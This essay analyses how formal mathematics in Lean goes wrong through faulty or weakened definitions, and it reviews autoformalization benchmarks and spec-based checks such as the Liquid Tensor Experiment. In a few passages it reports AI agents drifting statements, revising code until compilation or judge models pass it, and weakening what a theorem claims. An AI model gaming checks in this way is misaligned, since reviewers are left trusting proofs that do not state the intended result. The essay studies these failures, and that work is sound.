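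Contradictions like this can be hard to notice when each condition is sensible on its own. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports one in a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. One hypothesis concerned whether a list of zeros was complete, another concerned its order, and no list could satisfy both. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with a Lean formalization, calls vacuity the most important failure that successful compilation cannot rule out. If nothing could satisfy the definitions of its geometric objects, its main theorems would apply to no manifold (the kind of curved space it studies).

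### Weaker and stronger theorems

Some of these errors stop a proof from compiling and others make it easier. Many theorems have the form "every D is C", and the effect of a faulty definition depends on which side of the theorem it affects and in which direction it errs. Take the theorem that every prime larger than 2 is odd:

| Error | Resulting claim | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| D too narrow | Every prime larger than 10 is odd | Weaker, still true |
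| C too broad | Every prime larger than 2 is different from 4 | Weaker, still true |
| D too broad | Every prime is odd | Stronger, false because of 2 |
| C too narrow | Every prime larger than 2 is odd and not divisible by 3 | Stronger, false because of 3 |

Suppose it is true that everything in D is also in C. This stays true under either of the weakening errors, which shrink D or enlarge C, and the proof often becomes easier. The opposite errors enlarge D or shrink C, and the resulting statement may be false. As long as Lean's logic is consistent, a false statement has no proof.

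The misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem on the Xena blog belongs with the stronger claims. Its D is too broad because it includes 0, which makes the statement false. Anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck and has a good chance of finding out why.

The weaker claims give no such trouble. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem, which is that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set K reaches a maximum there. (A closed interval such as the numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included, is compact.) The conclusion should be the first of these lines, but their faulty version has the second:

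```
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The first line means that some single point x does at least as well as every point y. In the second, x may depend on y, so one can always choose x = y, and the claim reduces to f y ≤ f y. For example, the function f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, because a larger value always lies closer to 1, yet it satisfies the second line. The faulty theorem lists compactness and continuity among its hypotheses but needs neither, and Lean accepts its one-step proof. Mohammad and Sheikh also give a version that omits the requirement that K be nonempty. That version is false, since an empty set contains no x, so the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

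A theorem can also be weakened more subtly and still be useful. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version of a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5, which gives a looser bound. The Lean proof of the main theorem works with the looser bound, so the result is not in doubt. However, the formal proof does not establish the paper's estimate.

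A stronger claim can still be true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class omissions as errors that make a statement weaker and easier to prove. That is right when part of the conclusion is missing, but a missing hypothesis broadens D and makes the statement stronger. Their own example is another exercise from Axler, which asks for a subspace U of V that meets the null space of a linear map T from V to W only at zero and whose image under T is the whole range of T. Axler assumes that V has finite dimension. The Lean version omits this assumption, which they call necessary, but the theorem holds without it. By the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms, every subspace has a complement, and any complement of the null space will serve as U. The Lean version is unfaithful to the exercise, but a proof of it would also prove the exercise.

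A failed proof can expose an error only if the error makes the claim false. Even then, the failure is ambiguous, because a proof attempt can also fail when a true theorem is hard to prove. A counterexample shows that the claim is false, as it does for the Fermat statement. A successful proof rules out every error that would have made the claim false, but it doesn't rule out errors that only made the claim weaker.

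A successful proof can rule out some faulty definitions but not others, as the classification of finite simple groups shows. The Xena post describes Axiom Math's success in proving its formal statement as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left one of these groups off the list, the statement would be false and no proof could exist. The proof rules out such omissions across thousands of lines of unread definitions, which is substantial evidence. But if the definition of one entry were so loose that it also fitted groups that belong elsewhere, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove. If that entry fitted every finite simple group, the classification would be trivial.

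Autoformalization makes the imbalance worse, because false statements are discarded when nobody can prove them, while weakened ones compile and are kept. Lu and colleagues call it "statement drift" when a proof is difficult and the formal statement changes until it no longer covers the intended claim. Their examples include added assumptions and weakened conclusions. An added assumption narrows D and a weakened conclusion broadens C, so a successful proof cannot reveal either error.

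A single faulty definition can make one statement trivial and another false, since the same term may occur in the conclusion of one and the hypothesis of the other. The faulty "prime" makes it trivial that every number larger than 1 has a prime factor, but false that every prime is larger than 1. Whether anyone notices the fault depends on which of these statements they try to prove.

### How an error in a definition spreads

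A misstated theorem does limited damage inside a formal library. If a lemma is weaker than its author believes and a later proof needs the full strength of the intended version, Lean rejects the step. Lu and colleagues ran into this with a lemma that was supposed to produce certain projectors, a kind of quantum measurement, close to a given measurement on the same space. An early version compiled even though it accepted a trivial projector on an unrelated one-dimensional space, but the next stage of the argument needed the closeness, which the lemma did not provide.

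Mohammad and Sheikh worry about the opposite case, in which a theorem with too weak a hypothesis is used as a lemma in later proofs that should not exist. That can happen if the theorem rests on `sorry` or an added axiom. If its proof is complete, the theorem is true as stated in Lean, and so is anything that follows from it. A misstated theorem mainly misleads people who rely on its name or English description.

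A mistake in a definition, by contrast, changes every later theorem that uses the term, since the term merely abbreviates its definition. Suppose a library starts from the faulty "prime" and adds these notions:

- Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2. Now 1 and 3 are twin primes.
- A semiprime is a product of two primes. Now 7 is a semiprime, because it equals 1 × 7.
- The prime-counting function gives the number of primes up to n. Now its value at 10 is 5, although it should be 4.

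Each of these three definitions faithfully copies a textbook definition, and each is wrong because of the definition it builds on. A proof about semiprimes uses the same "prime" as the lemmas it cites, so its steps are consistent and Lean reports no error. Only a fact from outside the library, such as that 7 is not a semiprime, can reveal the mistake.

This also happens in more elaborate mathematics. Rammal and colleagues found that their agents sometimes replaced a complex basic object, such as a manifold, with an oversimplified definition, which could then "contaminate" many dependent statements. Feng and colleagues warn that one unfaithful item can make whole sections of a formal theory unusable. Bastounis and colleagues write that a single mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate all the results built on it. More precisely, when the mistranslated item is a definition, the later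 proofs remain valid but prove theorems about something else.

Correcting such an error late takes a lot of work, because existing proofs may depend on it. On April 29, 2026, the project run by Lu and colleagues had a single `sorry` left, in the main theorem, but 114 of its 283 target declarations still had unsettled statements, proofs or dependencies. As the agents restored the intended statements in May, the number of gaps rose to ten, because each new `sorry` marked a proof that had been missing all along. The number fell to zero on May 23.

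The faulty line can be hard for a reader to find because it may be far from the theorem. In the FormalSLT case, nothing in the theorem's own text showed that the time index was wrong. The project had 119 files, and the fault was in one of about ten declarations that determined what the theorem meant. The median case in LeanReviewBench also has 10 such declarations, but two cases have more than 4,700 each.

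## How often machine-written definitions are wrong

A faulty definition can spoil everything that depends on it. To judge whether definitions are a main weakness of autoformalization, we would also want to know what share of machine-written definitions are unfaithful, and what share of all unfaithful translations are due to a faulty definition. Researchers have begun to measure the first, but figures for the second are much harder to find.

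### Definitions that fail to compile

Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2025) ran an early test on definitions alone in *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs*, whose final version appeared that November as *Autoformalization in the Wild*. They collected 56 definitions from Wikipedia's pages on machine learning (Def_Wiki) and 30 from papers at a leading machine learning conference (Def_ArXiv). They chose machine learning because its concepts are fairly complex and less likely to already be in a proof assistant's library, where a model could have seen them in training. Earlier tests relied mostly on competition problems. The Wikipedia definitions are on average almost three times as long as the problems in miniF2F, a standard collection of competition problems.

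OpenAI's GPT-4o and two much smaller models, DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-8B, translated the definitions into Isabelle. Isabelle accepted 25 percent of GPT-4o's translations of miniF2F problems, but only 5 of its 46 definitions from the Wikipedia test set and 4 of its 30 from the papers. DeepSeekMath-7B, which specializes in mathematics, did exactly as well on definitions as GPT-4o. Isabelle accepted none of Llama3-8B's definitions.

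Zhang and colleagues sorted the failures into syntax errors, undefined references, and type errors. Undefined references were GPT-4o's most common problem and affected half of the Wikipedia definitions. Many were easy to repair because the model had used the right name for a concept and had only failed to import the file that contains it. Supplying the imports alone raised the pass rate on the Wikipedia definitions from 11 to 35 percent. The rate fell back to 20 percent when the researchers showed GPT-4o the relevant library definitions in its prompt.

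All of these figures count definitions that Isabelle accepted, whether or not they were faithful. One of the paper's examples shows the difference. The Bradley–Terry model, which is used to rank chess players, among other things, gives each competitor i a positive score pᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). GPT-4o defined a function that takes any two real numbers, without requiring them to be positive, and divides the first by their sum.

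With the right import, Isabelle accepts this. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the code doesn't mention probability or require the scores to be positive. For scores of 3 and −1 it returns 1.5, which can't be a probability. A pass rate is therefore at best an upper limit on the share of correct definitions. The models in this study are long out of date, so its pass rates are now mainly of historical interest.

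### Definitions that compile but are unfaithful

A much larger test measures compilation and faithfulness separately. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) draws about 52,000 items from 103 graduate textbooks, including about 10,000 definitions. A language model extracted the items, and when people checked a sample of 50 definitions, 49 were complete and correctly labeled. The task was to turn each item into Lean code, which Lean checked for compilation and a judge model checked for faithfulness.

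The best results on definitions came from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, given a carefully written prompt and worked examples from graduate mathematics. The first two rows below use that prompt. The last row covers the items with the deepest dependencies, about 600 statements and 100 definitions.

| Material | Compiled | Faithful, among those that compiled | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
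| Definitions | 28.5% | 58.5% | 16.7% |
| Theorems, examples and exercises | 21.7% | 35.9% | 7.8% |
| Items with the deepest dependencies | 14.6% | 17.8% | 2.6% |

About 285 of the 1,000 definitions compiled. Roughly 167 of these were faithful and 118 were not, so anyone who assumed that a compiled definition was correct would have been wrong for about two in five of the compiled definitions.

That figure is rough, because the judge model agreed with human labels on only 80 percent of a test set of definitions. It also describes a weak system. gpt-oss-120b was well behind the best models when the study came out in May 2026, and it had to write its code without error messages from Lean.

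The comparison between the rows is more informative, since the translator and the judge are the same throughout. Definitions compiled more often than theorem statements, and those that compiled were more often faithful. This is some evidence against the idea that definitions are the hard part, but some of the statements may have failed because of a definition. A statement in a graduate textbook often uses concepts that Mathlib lacks, and the prompt told the model to write any missing background itself. If it got one of those supporting definitions wrong, the table records a failed statement. Models specially trained to translate theorems handled definitions so poorly that Patel and colleagues left these models out of that part of the test.

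The last row shows the effect of deeper dependencies. *MathAtlas* links each item to the definitions it uses, those definitions to the ones they use, and so on. The longest such chain has about 6 links for a typical item in a book on set theory or logic, and about 50 in a book on Lie algebras. On statements in general, between 17 and 22 percent of gpt-oss-120b's output compiled, depending on the examples and instructions in the prompt, and between 35 and 44 percent of what compiled was faithful. On the items with the longest chains, the compile rate was only slightly lower, but the faithful share was about half as large. A plausible reason is that a model that can't find a concept in Mathlib writes a thin substitute, which compiles at least as easily as a faithful definition. The model also did better on definitions that Mathlib already contains, which it had probably seen in training.

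Depth would matter even for a far better model, because the chance of an error grows with the number of new definitions a statement rests on. Suppose each new definition has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n definitions is wrong is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for n = 10 and 63 percent for n = 100. Real errors are not independent, since a model that gets a convention wrong will tend to repeat the mistake. Still, a 1 percent error rate, though excellent for a single definition, is too high for a subject that needs a hundred new ones.

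### Compiler feedback and newer models

Most current systems compile the code they write, read the error messages and try again. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects faithfulness. (Ke Zhang, the lead author, is not the Lan Zhang of the Isabelle study.) The study used 227 theorem statements from four open textbooks, three for undergraduates and one for a first graduate course. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled and two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

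Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could send its code to Lean and read the error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but the number that compiled and failed the faithfulness test rose from 9 to 76. Lean's error messages describe problems in the code without comparing it to the textbook, so a model can get rid of an error by changing what the statement means.

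The full agent could also search Mathlib and ask a specialized model for a first draft. Its translations compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements, and the judges accepted 57.7 percent. Three reviewers then checked all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges did not accept, and at least two reviewers confirmed each of 54 as unfaithful. At least 27 percent of the agent's translations that compiled were therefore wrong.

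One of the 54 concerns the claim that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib sets the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to the zero matrix by default. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies both conditions without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false. The reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, which shows how easily a competent reader can overlook such an error.

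The length of a run was a useful warning sign. Across the versions of the agent that had feedback from Lean, the judges accepted 83 percent of translations from runs of one or two steps, but under 12 percent from runs of 19 to 24. The repeated repairs may not be the cause, because difficult statements take more steps. A reader with limited time could still check the longest runs first.

In October 2026 the same team tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with a single attempt and no tools. Their translations compiled for 94 and 96 percent of the statements, more than the older agent had managed with all its tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations of 83 percent of the statements from each model and rejected 54 translations that had compiled. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and classified only 4 as translation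 errors. They attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and 7 to one or both of these causes. In nine cases a Lean proof showed that two translations were equivalent although GPT-5.2 had graded them differently.

The clearest of the four errors involves a formula for the number of different abelian groups with n elements. For n = 4 there are two such groups. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to count the possible group structures on a Lean type with n elements, but when the code compared two structures, elaboration filled in the type's built-in multiplication for both. All structures then counted as the same, so the answer in the formal statement was always 1.

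It may seem odd that a judge could be mostly right about one system's errors and mostly wrong about another's. *Beyond Compilation* explains this with a formula from medical testing. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

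e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If f and m are both 10 percent, this comes to 79 percent for a system that gets 30 percent of its translations wrong, but only 8 percent for a system that gets 1 percent wrong. The judge is equally good in both cases, and the figure drops only because the second system makes fewer errors.

The result for the newer models, 4 in 54, would fit an error rate of around 1 percent, but nobody has measured that rate. The four errors are 0.5 percent of GPT-6 Astra's compiling translations and 1.4 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's. These figures are minimums because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. In a test, the same review procedure missed about one in six errors that people had already confirmed. Claude Opus 5.5 also reviewed its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even if the true rates were several times higher,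 they would be far below the older agent's 27 percent.

These results don't establish how well the newer models define concepts that Mathlib lacks. The task was always to produce a single theorem statement, and the agent had instructions not to invent definitions. The translations therefore had to use concepts that Mathlib already contains. Current models seem very good at choosing and combining such concepts in mostly undergraduate mathematics.

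### Whole textbooks

Meta's collection of 26 textbooks in Lean, which Rammal and colleagues call ATLAS, is the largest test of whole-book translation. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the work. The books contain 4,007 target items, including both definitions and theorems. By the project's own evaluation, 2,855 of them (71.3 percent) were successful. The rate ranged from 40 percent for a course on Lie groups to 99 percent for one on real analysis.

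The evaluation required the project to compile. A model then looked for the Lean code for each item, and three judge models graded it from 0 to 5, one for faithfulness, one for the integrity of the proof and one for code quality. An item passed if it received at least 3 on each scale. A single model therefore decided whether an item counted as faithful. A score of 3 allowed only "genuinely minor" differences from the textbook, such as slightly stronger technical assumptions. According to slides on the project from Groupe Calcul (2026), a French network for scientific computing, faithfulness is left to "an external actor (expert or LLM as a judge)".

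The success rate is hard to convert into an error rate. An item could fail because its proof was unfinished or its code was messy, so the 28.7 percent that failed were not all unfaithful. The system also ran the same evaluation during the work and sent failed items back for repair. The agents could keep revising an item until the judges passed it, so a pass is weaker evidence than it would be for a first attempt. Rammal and colleagues report the rate for each book but not for definitions and theorems separately.

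They did ask mathematicians who know Lean to review the Lean version of one book, Richard Stanley's notes on algebraic combinatorics. The reviewers marked 42 of the 53 entries as OK, some with a comment. They described a departure from the book in nine and marked two theorems as not OK. Both theorems depend on axioms that the agents had added in place of proofs.

Of the eleven entries that are not simply OK, six involve the way something is defined. Only one of these definitions is plainly wrong. It allows the zero vector as an eigenvector, and it appears in one of the two failed theorems. Most of the others define the same object in a different way. For example, the code counts Young tableaux (arrangements of numbers in a staircase of boxes) without defining a tableau, which the reviewers call mathematically equivalent. They say the same of the code's version of rank-symmetry, and the recursive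 definition of the q-binomial coefficients is also harmless. The reviewers note that the code departs from the book's definition of "graded" and, in another entry, defines one set of partitions in two ways, but they don't say whether anything is lost.

The review also shows that departing from the source can be an improvement. One theorem in the notes says that certain complex numbers of absolute value 1 must be roots of unity, meaning that some positive power of them equals 1. This is false as written, since (3 + 4i)/5 is a counterexample. The agents added the missing condition that the number must be an algebraic integer, a change that would count as unfaithful in a strict comparison with the source.

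For this book, wrong definitions were rare and missing proofs were the bigger problem. The results of the automatic evaluation were similar, with 37 of 39 items passing, and Rammal and colleagues take the agreement as support for their method. But the book had the third-highest success rate of the 26, and it deals largely with finite objects, such as partitions and graphs, that are easy to define in Lean. The oversimplified definitions the agents sometimes wrote were of geometric objects, namely manifolds and schemes. A review of the algebraic geometry course, where 60 percent of items passed, would be a much harder test of the judges.

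### The share of errors that lies in definitions

Some well-known mismatches between papers and their Lean code have nothing to do with definitions. The Xena post counts about 38 OpenAI theorems whose code does not state the paper's main result, roughly 13 percent of those with Lean code. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which the post still calls an impressive achievement. Even if every definition in that code is correct, the conjecture still lacks a formal proof. The count also does not show whether the definitions behind the other 250 or so theorems are faithful, and the post says that people have not yet checked the release systematically.

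Other projects report faulty definitions but not how often they occur. In Shum (2026), *From Lecture Notes to Lean*, an AI agent translates a probability textbook with 81 definitions and 127 theorems, and people check what the translations mean. A first version of the variance compiled but left out the condition that the relevant averages exist. Suppose a random positive whole number takes the value i with probability proportional to 1/i³. Its mean is finite, but its variance is infinite, because the sum of i² · 1/i³ = 1/i grows without limit. Mathlib's integral defaults to 0 in such cases, so the formal variance would be 0, as if the number never varied. The corrected version requires the averages to exist before it gives the variance as a number.

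Shum's project keeps its failed attempts, the reviewers' comments on them, and the agent's repairs. Such records could show how many first drafts of definitions were wrong and how many theorem failures came from a definition, but the paper gives neither figure. The error collections by Wang and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues don't show how often definitions are wrong either, because they sort mistakes by kind, such as a wrong domain, and the same kind of mistake can occur in a definition or a theorem.

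Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. In the small library built on the faulty "prime", the definitions of twin primes, semiprimes and the prime-counting function are wrong as well. Correcting "prime" corrects them all, so the library has one error if we count repairs, but four if we count items with the wrong meaning, plus any theorems that use them. ATLAS's evaluation counts missing proofs by repairs. If a theorem relies on a target lemma that has no proof, only the lemma fails, and the theorem can still pass.

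The number of repairs needed does not support the claim that definitions are the main failure. In *MathAtlas*, the same model did better on definitions than on statements, and the experts who read Stanley's book in Lean found one plainly wrong definition. The claim is much more plausible if we count all the items that a wrong definition affects, because faithfulness drops sharply as dependencies deepen. But the *MathAtlas* figures come from a weak model, and no comparable test has yet measured how often the best current models wrongly define concepts that Mathlib lacks.

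## Testing a definition by what can be proved about it

When Mathlib lacks a concept, readers have no trusted formal definition to compare a new one with. But people who know the concept already know many of the consequences a correct definition should have. They can write one of these as a formal statement and try to prove it from the new definition. If Lean accepts a proof of the statement's negation, either the definition or the expectation is wrong.

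### Tests for the faulty "prime"

The faulty definition counts n as prime if every divisor of n is 1 or n, which lets in the number 1. Here are some claims to try on it, with `sorry` in place of the proofs:

```
example : IsPrime 7 := sorry
example : ¬ IsPrime 6 := sorry
example : ¬ IsPrime 1 := sorry
theorem agrees : ∀ n : Nat, IsPrime n ↔ Nat.Prime n := sorry
```

The word `example` introduces a theorem without a name, `¬` means "not", and `Nat.Prime` is Mathlib's own definition of a prime.

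The weakest test is to prove that the definition applies to something. The definition here applies to 7, so it is not empty like `IsLargest`, the definition of a largest natural number. A wrong definition would also pass if it had at least one instance.

A list of known examples and non-examples is a stricter test. The faulty definition correctly classifies 2, 3, 5 and 7 as prime and 0, 4, 6 and 9 as not prime, so a list of only these numbers would not expose the error. Adding 1 as a non-example would expose it, because the only divisor of 1 is 1 and Lean can easily prove `IsPrime 1`. Definitions often go wrong at extremes such as 0, 1, the empty set or the zero vector, so any list should include them. The eigenvector predicate in Meta's textbook code would have failed such a test because it allowed the zero vector.

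One can also try to prove theorems that should hold for the concept. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is far deeper than the fact that 1 is not prime, but proving it does not expose the error here. The faulty definition includes all the real primes as well as 1, so the collection is still infinite. Fermat's little theorem says that a prime p divides aᵖ − a for every whole number a, and Euclid's lemma says that a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors. These theorems don't expose the error either, because 1 divides everything and so both hold for p = 1.

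Trying to prove a theorem can still reveal a fault in a definition that isn't visible in the finished theorem. The usual proof of Euclid's theorem multiplies all the numbers up to some number N together and adds 1. Some prime p divides the result. If p were N or less, it would also divide the product, and therefore 1, so p would be 1, which is not prime. This last step fails with the faulty definition, and a careful person would stop and wonder why. But a prover can get round the problem by choosing the smallest divisor larger than 1 instead of any prime divisor, and then the proof compiles.

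How a system responds when a prover gets stuck therefore matters. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that translated a combinatorics textbook of more than 500 pages into Lean. Some agents wrote the definitions and statements, and others wrote the proofs. An agent stuck on a proof could report a faulty statement to a shared list of issues or fix it directly. In one case the agents replaced a placeholder definition with the true one and reworked the proofs that depended on it.

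The faulty definition of "prime" does conflict with unique factorization, the theorem that every positive whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from order. If 1 counts as a prime, 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. Every positive whole number still has a factorization, so only the uniqueness part of the theorem reveals the mistake.

### Tests that a wrong definition would fail

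A test is useful only if a wrong definition would fail it. One can check this by deliberately breaking a correct definition and running the test again. The table shows the results for three wrong definitions. The first is the faulty "prime". The second, "odd primes only", leaves out 2. The third, "four divisors only", counts a number above 1 as prime if it is 2, 3, 5 or 7, or if none of those four divides it.

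| Claim | Faulty "prime" | Odd primes only | Four divisors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 is prime | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 6 is not prime | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| There are infinitely many primes | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 1 is not prime | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 2 is prime | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Unique factorization | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The definition with four divisors is correct for every number up to 120, so testing those numbers would reveal no error. It first fails at 121, which is 11 × 11. This error makes unique factorization unprovable, because 121 would be both a prime and a product of two primes.

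A test is useful if it lowers the share of wrong definitions among those that pass. Suppose that 10 out of 100 definitions are wrong and that the 90 correct ones pass. If all 10 wrong ones pass too, the share stays at 10 percent. If the test rejects 8 of them, 92 definitions pass and 2 of those are wrong, so the share falls to about 2 percent.

### Equivalent definitions and unique objects

A proof that two definitions are equivalent covers every case at once. The theorem `agrees` above is the statement that `IsPrime n` and `Nat.Prime n` hold for the same numbers. It fails only at n = 1, so an attempt to prove it reveals that case. Adding the condition `n ≠ 1` to the faulty definition makes the theorem provable.

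Proving an equivalence can also show that a seemingly missing condition isn't needed. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of a group, in which every element needs an inverse. The order of multiplication can matter in a group, so a reader might expect the definition to require that the inverse work on both sides. Lean's definition requires it only on the left, and one can prove that it then works on the right as well. A reader who compared the definition with a textbook line by line might wrongly report an omission.

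Proving a definition equivalent to another shows only that the two agree, so the proof's value depends on how much one trusts the second. Agreement with `Nat.Prime`, which people have reviewed and used for years, is strong evidence that a definition is correct, and much stronger than agreement between two AI drafts that nobody has read.

The most powerful test is a theorem that only the right concept could satisfy. Unique factorization comes close to this for primes. Take any collection of positive whole numbers, and suppose that every positive whole number is a product of members of the collection in exactly one way, where 1 counts as the product of no members at all. Then the collection has to be the primes:

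- It cannot contain 1, because then 1 and 1 × 1 would be further ways to write 1.
- It contains every prime p, because only 1 and p divide p, so p can only be the product of itself.
- It cannot contain a composite number such as 6, because 6 would then be both a member and the product of the members 2 and 3.

This leaves one gap in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0. A theorem about factorizing positive numbers doesn't determine whether a definition counts 0 as prime, so that case needs a separate test.

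For a structure such as the real numbers, the corresponding theorem determines the object up to isomorphism. Two structures are isomorphic if one can match their elements so that all the operations agree, which makes them the same for mathematical purposes. With this theorem, a reader can ignore how the library builds the object and study only the properties that single it out.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

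The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project in research mathematics, used all of these tests. In December 2020 Peter Scholze challenged others to formally verify a theorem by Dustin Clausen and himself that he thought might be his most important. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led the project. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists took part, and they completed the Lean proof on July 14, 2022.

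The theorem says that

Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for all i ≥ 1

where M is a space of measures, V is a kind of vector space called a p-Banach space, and Ext assigns a sequence of groups Ext⁰, Ext¹, Ext² and so on to any two objects of a suitable kind. Because the theorem says that certain groups are zero, it is a very poor test of the definition of those groups. If someone had defined every Ext group as zero, the theorem would be trivial.

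After finishing, the team joked that they might have done exactly this by accident, according to the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment*. They then wrote a folder of examples for mathematicians with little experience of Lean. Messages from July 18, 2022, in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a record of the Lean users' forum, show them working out what to put in it. One member asked whether an example for p-Banach spaces would mean proving a known theorem about them. Another saw a chance to confirm that Mathlib had the real numbers right. The finished files contain every type of test described above:

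- Instance: for 0 < p ≤ 1, the sequences of real numbers aᵢ for which the sum of |aᵢ|ᵖ is finite form a p-Banach space.
- Known example: Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is isomorphic to ℤ/n, the integers modulo n, for every n other than 0. This is a standard first exercise on Ext.
- Expected theorem: multiplying a vector in a p-Banach space by a number r multiplies its length by |r|ᵖ.
- Equivalent definition: the space M, which the project builds up from finite pieces, is isomorphic to a space of Radon measures that the files define separately.
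- Unique object: any ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least one is isomorphic to Lean's real numbers, in exactly one way.

The exercise on Ext answers the joke by showing that Ext¹ is not always zero, since ℤ/n has two elements when n = 2. The case n = 1 would not have shown this, because ℤ/1 is the zero group.

Commelin and Topaz (2023) explain the reasoning behind these files in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*. The theorem's statement depends on several thousand definitions, including those in Mathlib, and few readers will trace them all. A specification, or spec, is a much shorter list of facts about how an object behaves. Commelin and Topaz compare it to software developers' test suites and apply the duck test: if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is one. This kind of reasoning, inference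 to the best explanation, can make a definition very credible but does not prove that it matches what a mathematician has in mind.

The team often wrote the spec before the definition. A contributor could introduce Ext with `sorry` as its content and immediately state the properties it should satisfy, and others could start using those statements in their own proofs. When the team later had to extend Ext from single objects to complexes (sequences of objects), Lean flagged every proof that relied on the details of the old definition, while proofs that used only the spec should still have worked.

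An early spec for Ext had two main conditions. Ext⁰(X, Y) had to be the group of maps from X to Y, and the groups had to form long exact sequences, which link the Ext groups of an object to those of its parts. Neither condition is enough alone. A definition that made every Ext group zero would meet the second condition, because the sequences would be trivially exact, but it would get Ext⁰ wrong. If a definition instead got Ext⁰ right and made all the later groups zero, the sequences would not be exact.

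A wrong definition can still satisfy both conditions. For example, both still hold if we add to each group from Ext¹ onwards a copy of the true group just before it. The exercise rules this out, because Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) would have n² elements instead of n. A theorem in the examples folder also rules out every such variant at once. It shows that Ext is universal, meaning that if another sequence of groups satisfies the same general rules, any map from the first term of Ext to the first term of that sequence extends to all the later terms in exactly one way. Any two sequences with this property and the same first term are isomorphic.

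Commelin and Topaz think mistakes that make a theorem hold for uninteresting reasons are quite rare, because an honest mathematician writing a formal proof relies on a mental picture of the objects. This argument is harder to apply to an AI system, especially one that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, but the spec works the same way whoever wrote the definition.

### The classification of finite simple groups

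The main theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment did little to test the definitions, but the classification of finite simple groups is a much better test. Finite groups break down into finite simple groups much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, 16 infinite families of groups of Lie type, and 26 sporadic groups that belong to no family. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the Lean proof, which has about 43.1 million lines.

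The formal statement is in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and review following people's plans. The file containing it imports more than 250,000 lines of the library, including the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions that nobody was known to have checked when the Xena post appeared in November 2026. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, considered the existence of the proof the best evidence for the statement.

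The strength of this evidence depends on the form of the definitions. Suppose the infinite families are correct and each sporadic entry has the form "G is isomorphic to this particular group". The 26 true sporadic groups are all finite and simple, no two are isomorphic, and none belongs to an infinite family, so the formal theorem implies that each matches one of the 26 sporadic entries. Each entry can match only one of them, so if an entry described any other group, some true sporadic group would match no entry and the theorem would be false.

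Proving the theorem rules out every mistake in the sporadic entries except a wrong label, even though the thousands of lines of code remain unread. If the code had swapped the names of M₁₁ and M₁₂, which have 7,920 and 95,040 elements, the list would still be complete and the theorem would still be true.

The argument fails if an entry is a loose condition instead of a particular group. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every non-commutative finite simple group has an even number of elements. The commutative ones are the cyclic groups of prime order. If one sporadic entry on the list required only that G have an even number of elements, the classification would follow from their theorem. Lean would accept this much shorter proof even if the other 25 sporadic entries were nonsense.

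The infinite families need to be checked separately. If one were broad enough to include a sporadic group by mistake, the entry for that group could be wrong without making the theorem false. The theorem would also remain true if a family included groups that are not simple. For example, the alternating group on four symbols is not simple, but a definition that started at four symbols instead of five would leave the theorem true. The hypothesis could also contain an error, since too narrow a definition of "simple" would make the theorem weaker. Mathlib already defines simple groups, so a reader mainly needs to confirm that the statement uses that definition.

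The proof therefore reduces the work of checking the list. For the Monster, the largest sporadic group, with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, readers need to check only that the entry refers to one particular group. This is much easier than establishing that a long construction produces the Monster, and it lets them concentrate on the infinite families.

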